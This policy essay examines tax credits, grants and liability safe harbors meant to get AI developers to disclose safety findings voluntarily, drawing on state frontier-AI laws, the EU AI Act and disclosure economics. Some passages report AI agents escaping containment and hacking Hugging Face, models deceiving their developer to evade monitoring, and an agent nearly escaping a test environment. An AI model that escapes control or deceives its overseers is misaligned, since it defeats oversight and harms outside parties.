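# Tax incentives and liability safe harbors for voluntary safety disclosure by AI developers

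## What must AI developers already disclose, and what is left to choice?

Through tax incentives and liability safe harbors for voluntary safety disclosure, a government would reward an AI company for sharing safety information that no law requires it to share. The reward could be a lower tax bill or protection from some lawsuits and penalties. The information could be test results or reports of incidents and near misses. Such a reward is useful only where the law does not already require disclosure, and legal requirements have grown quickly. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a disclosure law for developers of the most powerful AI models, and the European Union applies its own rules.

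AI developers can choose whether to disclose much of what goes wrong inside their companies. California's SB 53 requires them to report serious safety incidents, but not every incident qualifies. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, this event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI has also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in AI models, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. SB 53 imposes no general duty to report such behavior.

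### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify these companies by their revenue and the amount of computation used in training. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure to secure it, caused harm or materially raised the risk of harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Hugging Face hack was an incident, but it would have been a near miss if OpenAI had caught the agents on their way out.

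Disclosure is voluntary when no law requires it, and it can go to the public, to a government or to other developers. A published report reaches all three, but a developer can also use a confidential channel to inform a government or another trusted body without telling the public or its competitors.

Governments can encourage disclosure through tax relief, direct subsidies or safe harbors. Tax relief lowers what a company owes. A tax credit is subtracted from the tax itself, while a deduction is subtracted from taxable income and so saves only the tax rate times the amount deducted. In a direct subsidy, the government pays for some of the work, for example through a grant for outside testing. A safe harbor protects a party from some legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. For instance, a state might promise not to fine a developer over an incident that the developer reported promptly.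 Illinois legislators considered a liability safe harbor for AI developers in SB 3444, which failed.

### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and followed the governor's veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 only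 California's is in force.

The three acts share most of their wording, including a two-step threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report certain incidents and publish a short "transparency report" with each new model. For smaller developers, this report contains little about safety and covers facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

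The main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. California's penalty clause, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), begins with "a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit". The penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same limit. A smaller frontier developer, such as one with $400 million in revenue, must still report an incident, but it faces no fine under these clauses if it fails to do so.

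| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵, by presumption |
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
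| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
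| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |

The state penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that just meets the threshold for being large. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be about $300 million.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a "disclosure statement". It covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but not how its models behave. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to the codified New York text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

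### What counts as an incident

A developer's duty to report in the three states depends on a defined term, "critical safety incident", and that term depends in turn on "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident is then any of these:

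- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

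Under the state laws, only the deception clause requires developers to report an incident that harmed nobody, and it is narrow. A thief could copy the weights of a frontier model without triggering an incident report, as long as the theft injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage. The outcome of the Hugging Face case is unsurprising under these definitions. A cyberattack by unsupervised agents is listed as dangerous conduct, but it is reportable only if it causes physical injury or catastrophic harm, or if the agents also deceived their developer in the way just described.

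The deadlines differ more than the definitions do. California gives developers 15 days to report after they discover an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start earlier in the investigation, once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The initial report is brief in each state, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

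Few people will read these reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. The agencies may share them with other parts of government and will publish anonymized, aggregated summaries each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the acts sets up a channel for sharing one developer's report with another. Confidentiality protects developers less than a safe harbor would. The acts leave existing rights and remedies intact, so filing a report gives a developer no defense if an injured person sues.

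### What developers must say about their tests

Under each act, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and it must follow that framework or face a penalty. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It need not publish the underlying tests, and it may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

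Illinois adds a check on this self-description by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit must cover compliance with the framework and transparency rules, but it need not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act.

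The rules require less disclosure about unreleased models. Suppose a developer finds in an internal test that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. No incident report is due because nobody has been harmed. No transparency report is due either, because the model has no outside users, and lending it to outside experts for evaluation does not count as release. Large developers must still send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use* of their models, every three months by default. In California, a developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. The three acts do not require the company to tell anyone about the pathogen result if its revenue is below the threshold or it shelves the model after the test.

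An employee might still reveal what a company does not disclose. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger to the public. All three acts also forbid companies to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether the statements are required or voluntary, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

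### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets lower thresholds for both training compute and harm. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to the death of even one person or serious harm to a person's health, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, to a breach of fundamental-rights law, or to serious harm to property or the environment. The definition still excludes near misses.

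A code of practice that companies may sign to show they comply with the EU AI Act sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The act itself gives no number of days. The code counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured. European regulators can also demand technical documentation that includes evaluation results, but the public has no right to see it.

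### What stays voluntary

The line between required and voluntary disclosure may move. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*), and New York's new AI office may add reporting requirements by regulation. A federal standard is still only a possibility, which *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) ties to the results of the November midterm elections. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

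| Information | Already required | Left to choice |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses and lesser incidents | In the three states, a report when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | All other near misses; in the three states, also incidents without physical injury or catastrophic damage |
| Evaluation detail | Published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers; fuller results to EU regulators on request | Publication of full results and methods, of redacted passages, and of tests for lesser risks |
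| Findings about unreleased models | Confidential summaries to the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, from large developers | Findings about shelved models or lesser risks; any sharing with the public or other developers |
| Developers under the thresholds | Above 10²⁶ operations but at or below $500 million in revenue: incident reports and basic facts at release. EU incident duties start at about 10²⁵ operations | In the three states, risk summaries from developers under the revenue line, and all safety reporting from those under the compute line |

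## Why do developers keep safety findings to themselves?

Most AI companies volunteer little about the risks of their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) examined 13 companies and found that only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Companies disclosed more about what their models can do, since good capability scores help sell the models.

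This silence is a puzzle for economic theory. Under simple assumptions, a company with bad news gains nothing by hiding it.

### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so and charge for 100. Buyers can then infer that an unlabeled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 apples does best to say 99. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and every lower number, until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to label it. Vagueness doesn't help either. If a seller promises "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised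 seven.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman facing a customer. The customer adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any missing information is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom suggested that such models could also describe a regulated company facing its regulator.

AI developers would publish their safety results without a government reward if disclosure had no downside for them and buyers could check the results and tell when a developer was holding something back. Under those conditions, the developer with the best results would publish them, the next best would follow, and customers would assume the worst about anyone who stayed silent.

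### Where the argument fails

Disclosure has a cost if it helps competitors. The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia included a fixed cost of disclosure in his 1983 model. As Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarizes it, companies in that model disclose only results above a threshold, which rises with the cost.

Suppose that developers' safety scores range evenly from 0 to 100, that each point is worth $1 million in sales, and that publishing a score gives competitors information that costs the developer $10 million. A developer with a score of 20 makes $20 million in sales if it publishes, which leaves $10 million after the competitive cost. It earns the same $10 million if it stays silent, because customers assume it has the average score of silent developers, which is 10. Every developer below 20 earns more by staying silent. If the competitive cost doubles to $20 million,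 the threshold doubles to 40.

It is hard to share safety information without helping competitors. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers share risks, near misses and safeguards with one another but give commercially sensitive training details only to governments. They concede that these categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a capability. Rivals may also respond to a warning by speeding up their own development.

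The argument also fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold even information that would not change their company's future earnings. One answer is that a silent manager may have no news. Suppose there are 100 developers with the same range of scores and no cost of disclosure, but half of them never ran the test. The 50 untested developers would have scored 50 on average. About 21 of the tested developers score below 41, averaging about 21. If those 21 stay silent, the silent group averages about 41, so each of them looks better than it is. If 90 of the 100 developers had run the test, the score below which tested developers stay silent would fall to 24.

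As the Transparency Index illustrates, an outsider who sees no risk results from a company may not know whether it ran no tests or withheld results it disliked. Silence about near misses is even harder to interpret, because customers have no reason to expect a report in any given month.

Finally, a report may alert injured people to a legal claim they did not know they had, or help them prove that the company knew of a danger and released the model anyway. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to publish stress test results that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on AI risk modeling thought that safe harbors could help, especially when a developer discloses a risk before it has a fix.

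*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes the opposing view, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible for a company whose records show careful work. But records of an ignored warning would help the other side in court, and such warnings are the findings that most need to be disclosed.

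### When a developer will report

These considerations fit into one condition. A developer reports voluntarily if

*B* + *R* > *C* + *L* + *K*

where *B* is its own benefit from reporting, such as customers' trust or advice on a fix, and *R* is any reward from the government. On the other side, *C* is the cost of preparing the report, *L* is the added expected liability, and *K* is the competitive loss. The added liability is the difference between what the company expects to pay in fines, damages and legal fees if it reports and what it expects to pay if it doesn't. It can be negative for a company with a good record.

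Suppose a developer discovers a near miss. Reporting it would bring $1 million in goodwill, but would cost $500,000 to prepare and lose the developer $1 million to competitors. It would also raise the chance of a $100 million court judgment over a related flaw from 2% to 5%, which adds $3 million in expected liability. The costs total $4.5 million, so the developer stays silent unless it is paid more than $3.5 million to report. A safe harbor that removed all the added liability would still leave costs of $1.5 million against $1 million in goodwill. If the developer could also report confidentially and cut the competitive loss to $200,000, it would report without any payment, as long as the goodwill was still worth more than $700,000.

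| Instrument | Effect on the condition |
|---|---|
| Tax credit or deduction for disclosure | Raises *R* |
| Grant toward preparing reports | Lowers *C* |
| Smaller fine for companies that report | Lowers the part of *L* that comes from fines |
| Liability safe harbor | Lowers *L* for the claims it covers |
| Evidentiary privilege (a rule that keeps a document out of evidence) | Lowers *L* by making the report less useful to a plaintiff |
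| Confidential channel | Lowers *K* and usually *L*, but also lowers *B* |
| Access to other developers' reports in return for one's own | Raises *B* |

A confidential channel lowers the developer's benefit because people can't give it credit for a report they never see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers how much to publish about outside evaluators' reviews of a developer, finds that secrecy may make developers more willing to host the reviews. But outsiders then learn nothing about the findings and can't judge whether the company dealt with them. Kolt and colleagues propose the exchange of reports in the last row, which would give developers access to others' reports only if they contribute their own.

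Payments and legal protection also encourage developers to disclose different findings. If the possible judgment in the example were $1 billion, the added liability would be $30 million, and the $4 million reward that was enough before would be far too small. A flat payment mostly encourages disclosure of the findings that create the least liability, whereas a safe harbor becomes more valuable to the developer as the possible judgment grows.

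### Discounts for companies that report themselves

A government controls its own fines more directly than it controls private lawsuits. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a government can lower fines for violators who come forward, without encouraging more violations.

In their model, a violation carries a penalty *s*, and the authority detects it with probability *p*. A violator who stays silent therefore expects to pay *p* × *s*. The authority offers a smaller, certain charge to anyone who reports, and a violator accepts if the charge is no more than *p* × *s*. If the penalty is $50 million and the authority detects one violation in ten, silence costs $5 million on average, so a violator who can settle for $4.9 million will report.

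| Charge for those who report | Do violators report? | A violation pays if it brings in more than |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | No | $5 million |
| $4.9 million | Yes | $4.9 million |
| $2.5 million | Yes | $2.5 million |
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing |

A $4.9 million penalty for companies that report themselves loses almost no deterrence, because it makes the violation newly worthwhile only for those that would gain between $4.9 million and $5 million from it. Full forgiveness brings in the same reports but makes any profitable violation worth committing, because the company can confess afterward without penalty. The result also holds when harm happens by chance, as when a factory takes precautions against a spill and reports one if it happens. An AI incident is more like this case than like a deliberate violation.

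The authority saves the cost of investigating violators who report themselves, but it must keep investigating everyone else at the same rate, because without the threat of investigation nobody would pay the reduced charge. It must also process more reports and collect more payments, which may not be worthwhile for minor violations.

The discount in this example is 90%, and a regulator who only halved the fine would receive no reports. Kaplow and Shavell thought that penalty reductions in practice were often too small to have much effect. They also thought that some violators stay silent because they underestimate the risk of punishment or don't realize they have broken a rule, and others because they know they are unlikely to be caught. A developer that puts its chance of detection at one in 50 expects to pay $1 million if it stays silent, so it won't report a violation and pay $4.9 million.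 Such low chances of detection could be common among AI developers, since the evidence of an internal failure may exist only on the company's own servers.

The theory is less useful for near misses, because a near miss that breaks no law carries no fine to reduce. Even where the law requires a report, the fine for silence may be too small to matter. With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is $100,000, compared with $3 million of added liability in the earlier example. Reduced fines also don't limit private lawsuits, which can affect what a company writes down.

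### What lawyers do after a cyberattack

The best evidence on this effect comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. After a breach, a company often hires a law firm, which brings in technical investigators. Communications that help a lawyer give legal advice are generally privileged, and the law also protects documents prepared for expected litigation. The company can therefore hope to keep the investigators' findings from anyone who sues.

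Legal privilege has become a less certain protection. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report its lawyers had commissioned, and in 2021 another court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to do the same. According to Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, the court viewed the Clark Hill investigation as business work, not preparation for litigation.

Many lawyers responded by avoiding written reports. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterward. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases.

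When investigators do write reports, lawyers edit them closely. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted nothing recommended in writing, because a company that followed only three of nine recommendations would look negligent if one of the other six could have stopped the next attack. Lawyers were also more willing to commission a report if the company's security had been good. This supports *Catastrophic Liability*'s argument that documentation helps careful companies, but it also means the worst failures are the least documented.

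Insurers contributed to the practice. Many cyber insurance policies send the customer straight to a law firm after a breach, and law firms that depended on insurers for work were especially likely to insist that no final report be written. The practice also hurt insurers, because lawyers often refused to share written findings with them for fear of losing the privilege.

Investigators said the missing reports made it harder for companies to fix their weaknesses. Staff had no document to show managers when asking for money, and advice changed as lawyers passed it on. Many lawyers replied that spoken briefings were enough, though several disagreed.

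Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. Still, lawyers and investigators described the same behavior, and the lawyers openly gave litigation as their reason. The researchers propose protecting investigation documents whether or not a lawyer was involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence.

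Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI systems, see no reason to think AI will avoid the same problem. They want governments to change liability rules and the rules on what companies must hand over in court, so that companies don't hide or destroy incident data. Their prediction is based on cyber insurance, not on findings about AI developers, but the incentive is similar.

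### The option not to test

A company can also avoid a damaging record by never looking for the problem. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw, and finding the flaw early would save the developer $10 million. The test is worth $2 million on average, so the developer runs it. But if documented knowledge of the flaw would add $8 million to the developer's expected liability, finding it is worth only $2 million. The test is then worth only $400,000 on average, less than it costs, so the developer skips it.

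Heavier penalties for hiding known flaws can make this worse, because developers can avoid them by not looking for flaws. Rewarding developers for disclosing findings has the opposite effect. In this example, paying more than $3 million for each disclosed finding would make the test worthwhile again.

The law limits how much a developer can gain by not knowing about risks. The three state laws hold large developers to their published risk frameworks, so the temptation to stay ignorant is greatest with lesser risks and at smaller companies. *Catastrophic Liability* also argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in lawsuits over harm. If so, a court could treat a developer's failure to run a standard test as negligence in itself.

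Courts rarely protect the results of cybersecurity tests that a company runs before any breach. Most of the people whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed still considered the danger that lawyers would discourage such tests more theoretical than real, because the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the legal risk. Lawyers did tone down alarming results, and one told a forensics team to leave a terrible assessment "in draft form". AI developers may have less reason to keep testing, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on other people, whereas a company that prevents a cyberattack protects itself.

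## How would a tax credit for safety disclosure work?

Two American proposals would use the tax code to reward AI developers, mainly for spending on safety work. A company would have to publish certain information to qualify, but it wouldn't receive more money for disclosing more.

### A credit for safety research

The simpler plan, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, is a short memo that the advocacy group released in March 2025. It calls for a 25% tax credit for research in eight areas: security, safety, alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. To claim the credit, a developer would have to:

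- spend more on this research than it did the year before;
- publish the findings, with redactions where security requires them;
- maintain a public safety framework that covers risk assessment, security, human oversight and responses to incidents.

The credit would expire after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and Congress a reason to review it.

The framework condition would achieve less now than it would have in 2025, because the three state laws impose a similar duty on large frontier developers. For those companies, it would add only topics the state laws leave out, such as fair treatment of users. The condition would still matter for smaller developers.

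The group wanted Congress to include the credit in the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes this as a major advantage of using the tax system for AI policy. Axios reported that lawmakers would probably accept an incentive more easily because Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation. A House committee's draft of the same bill would have banned state AI regulation for ten years, according to Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill*. The law that Congress passed in July 2025 contained neither the credit nor the ban.

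### What $40 million of research would earn

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* explains the group's plan with an imaginary developer, Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A 25% rate gives $10 million, which Haykel calls "the tax-exempt portion" that Matrix can use to lower its tax bill. This wording makes it unclear whether the $10 million is a credit or a deduction.

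The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so Matrix would owe $210 million without any relief. A $10 million credit would cut the bill to $200 million. If the government instead exempted $10 million of income from tax, Matrix would pay 21% of $990 million, or $207.9 million, and save only $2.1 million. The subsidy would fall from 25% of the research spending to about 5%.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, suggests a deduction instead. A company would subtract a safety researcher's salary from its income as usual, then subtract another 50% of the salary. On a salary of $200,000, the additional $100,000 deduction saves $21,000, the same as a 10.5% credit. The additional deduction would have to be about 119% of the salary to match a 25% credit.

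The cost to the public also depends on whether the credit applies to all research spending or only to the increase from the year before. If Matrix's spending rose from $38 million to $40 million, the credit would apply to $40 million in the first case and $2 million in the second.

| Design | Matrix saves | Public cost per dollar of increased spending |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all $40 million | $10 million | $5.00 |
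| Tax exemption for income equal to 25% of all $40 million | $2.1 million | $1.05 |
| 25% credit on the $2 million increase | $500,000 | $0.25 |

In Haykel's example, the credit applies to the whole sum, and the increase only determines whether a company qualifies. A small increase would be enough. If Matrix raised its spending by $100,000 each year, it would collect about $96 million in credits over the ten years, while spending a total of only $5.5 million more than if its budget had stayed at $38 million a year. With normal inflation, the budget would pay for less research each year.

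A credit on only the increase in spending costs the government much less but gives a weak incentive, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. Suppose Matrix's spending rises by $2 million every year. If it adds a one-off $1 million project this year, it gains $250,000 in credit now and loses $250,000 the next year. Congress could avoid this by measuring increases against spending in a fixed year.

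### Why the worst findings would stay hidden

Suppose Matrix's research uncovers a flaw that would cost the company $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales if disclosed. Even with the full $10 million credit, publishing the finding would leave Matrix $40 million worse off than staying silent.

Matrix may not have to forgo much of its credit to keep the flaw private. A company chooses which spending to claim, so if the flaw turned up in a $1 million project, Matrix could leave that project out. It would still have $39 million of qualifying research, more than the previous year's $38 million, and would lose only $250,000 of its credit. To prevent this, the law could require a developer to publish the findings of all its safety research or lose the entire credit. Even then, the credit would not match the cost of revealing this flaw unless Matrix spent $200 million a year on qualifying research.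 The pressure to disclose would depend on the developer's research budget, rather than on the seriousness of the finding as it should.

The credit could still lead to more testing. If there is a one-in-five chance that Matrix finds something too costly to publish, the $10 million credit is worth $8 million on average before the research starts. But because the company decides whether to claim the credit after seeing the results, the published research would be skewed toward favorable results.

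Most incidents and near misses during normal operation fall outside the scheme because they aren't research findings. A developer could qualify by publishing interpretability papers without disclosing that an AI agent nearly escaped its test environment.

### Tax secrecy

Publication has to be a separate condition of the credit because Section 6103 of the US tax code makes tax returns and the information in them confidential. Unless an exception applies, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can't reveal what research a company described in its claim, or even whether it claimed the credit.

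Secrecy also makes a developer's silence harder to interpret. If people knew that a developer had claimed the credit for three years and then stopped, they might suspect an unwelcome finding. Without a list of claimants, they can't tell a company that withdrew from one that never applied. Congress could write an exception to this secrecy into the law, or require developers to register publicly with another agency before they claim the credit. It would also need to decide how much of a claim the IRS may show to outside AI experts.

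### Developers that owe no tax

An ordinary tax credit has no immediate value to a company that owes no tax, and some leading developers have large losses. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). It expected to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Company accounts and tax returns measure losses differently, but companies with losses this large may not owe federal income tax for years.

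US law generally lets companies save unused business credits for up to 20 years, but waiting reduces a credit's value. If a company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $10 million credit that it can first use in ten years is worth about $3.9 million today. Profitable competitors such as Google and Microsoft could use the full amount at once.

Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for developers that lose money. With a refundable credit, the IRS would pay Matrix $10 million even if the company owed no tax. With a transferable credit, Matrix could sell its claim to a profitable company, probably for somewhat less than $10 million. A deduction is less useful to an unprofitable developer, because it only adds to losses that the developer can't yet use.

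### Credits for buyers and repayment after failures

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader scheme in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 article in the *SMU Law Review*. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. Their scheme would offer a credit for safety research, give tax incentives to customers who buy secure AI products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also included escalating tax penalties for companies that failed to comply.

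According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed that draft, the research incentive would cover spending that the government can verify, such as alignment research, training staff in secure design, testing models against attacks, and making the models' decisions understandable. Customers would get their credit for systems that met safety standards, such as those of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standards body ISO.

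*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), a separate essay, gives the example of a 10% credit on what a business pays to use a certified model. A business that spent $1 million would save $100,000 in tax. If a developer had $1 billion in eligible sales, its customers would save $100 million, ten times what Matrix would receive for its research. The developer would benefit even if it was losing money, since its customers would claim the credit. The incentive would also reach foreign developers that sell to Americans.

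A developer might reveal a $50 million flaw to avoid losing $100 million in customer discounts, if certification required full disclosure and the certifier would probably find anything the developer withheld. If the certifier saw only what the developer chose to show it, the $100 million would give the developer a reason to hide the flaw.

Taking back tax benefits can also discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer has claimed $10 million a year for five years and must repay it all after a serious safety failure. If the failure isn't already public, reporting it would cost the company $50 million. A smaller repayment for companies that report themselves would reduce this problem, as Kaplow and Shavell's discount does for fines.

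A refundable deposit has a similar weakness. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes a system in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. A developer that discovers a problem a month before the period ends has good reason to delay disclosing it until the deposit is returned.

### Who decides what counts as safety research

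Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Treasury and the IRS would run the credit. They would be allowed but not required to consult NIST, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies about definitions and eligibility rules. The plan does not assign those agencies to review individual claims.

Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file taxes and governments know how to audit them. That experience would help the IRS check that Matrix spent $40 million, but it would help less in deciding whether the work was safety research. Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the technical knowledge to judge such claims, and that serious work is hard to tell from superficial work without accepted measures of AI safety. To address this, Eyal and Arbel proposed in the draft to start with broad categories of spending and refine them as the field matures.

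The proposal is modeled on the tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. A company can claim that credit only after the Food and Drug Administration has designated its drug as an orphan drug, so tax officials don't have to make the medical judgment. NIST could do the same for safety research, but its task would be harder. A disease is rare if few people have it, whereas much AI research improves both safety and performance. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions can count as alignment research, but it also makes the chatbot easier to sell.

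Because of this overlap, companies could game the credit by claiming it for ordinary product development. Arbel accepts this concern but argues that developers have little reason to cheat. They already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work, especially when discovery could damage their reputation. Arbel thinks the credit's purpose is to change how a company divides its resources. To show why this is needed, he notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% to 2%.

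That reply is persuasive about diverting money, but a company can relabel spending without diverting any. A developer with a $1 billion research budget could reclassify $40 million of existing work as safety research and claim $10 million, with only some extra accounting. The risk to its reputation would be small, because the public couldn't see the claim. Companies have relabeled spending to get other research tax breaks.

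### Other ways to pay

Governments can also subsidize safety work through research grants. The usual case for these grants, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, is that research has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. The paper argues that AI safety research probably has both features, so companies do too little of it.

A grant works better than a tax credit when test results might be embarrassing, because the agency can require the developer to commit to publishing them before testing starts, whereas a company considering a credit can see the results before deciding whether to publish. Grants also work for companies that owe no tax and for independent evaluators. But the agency needs experts to choose the projects, and a developer that fears what a test will show can decline to apply.

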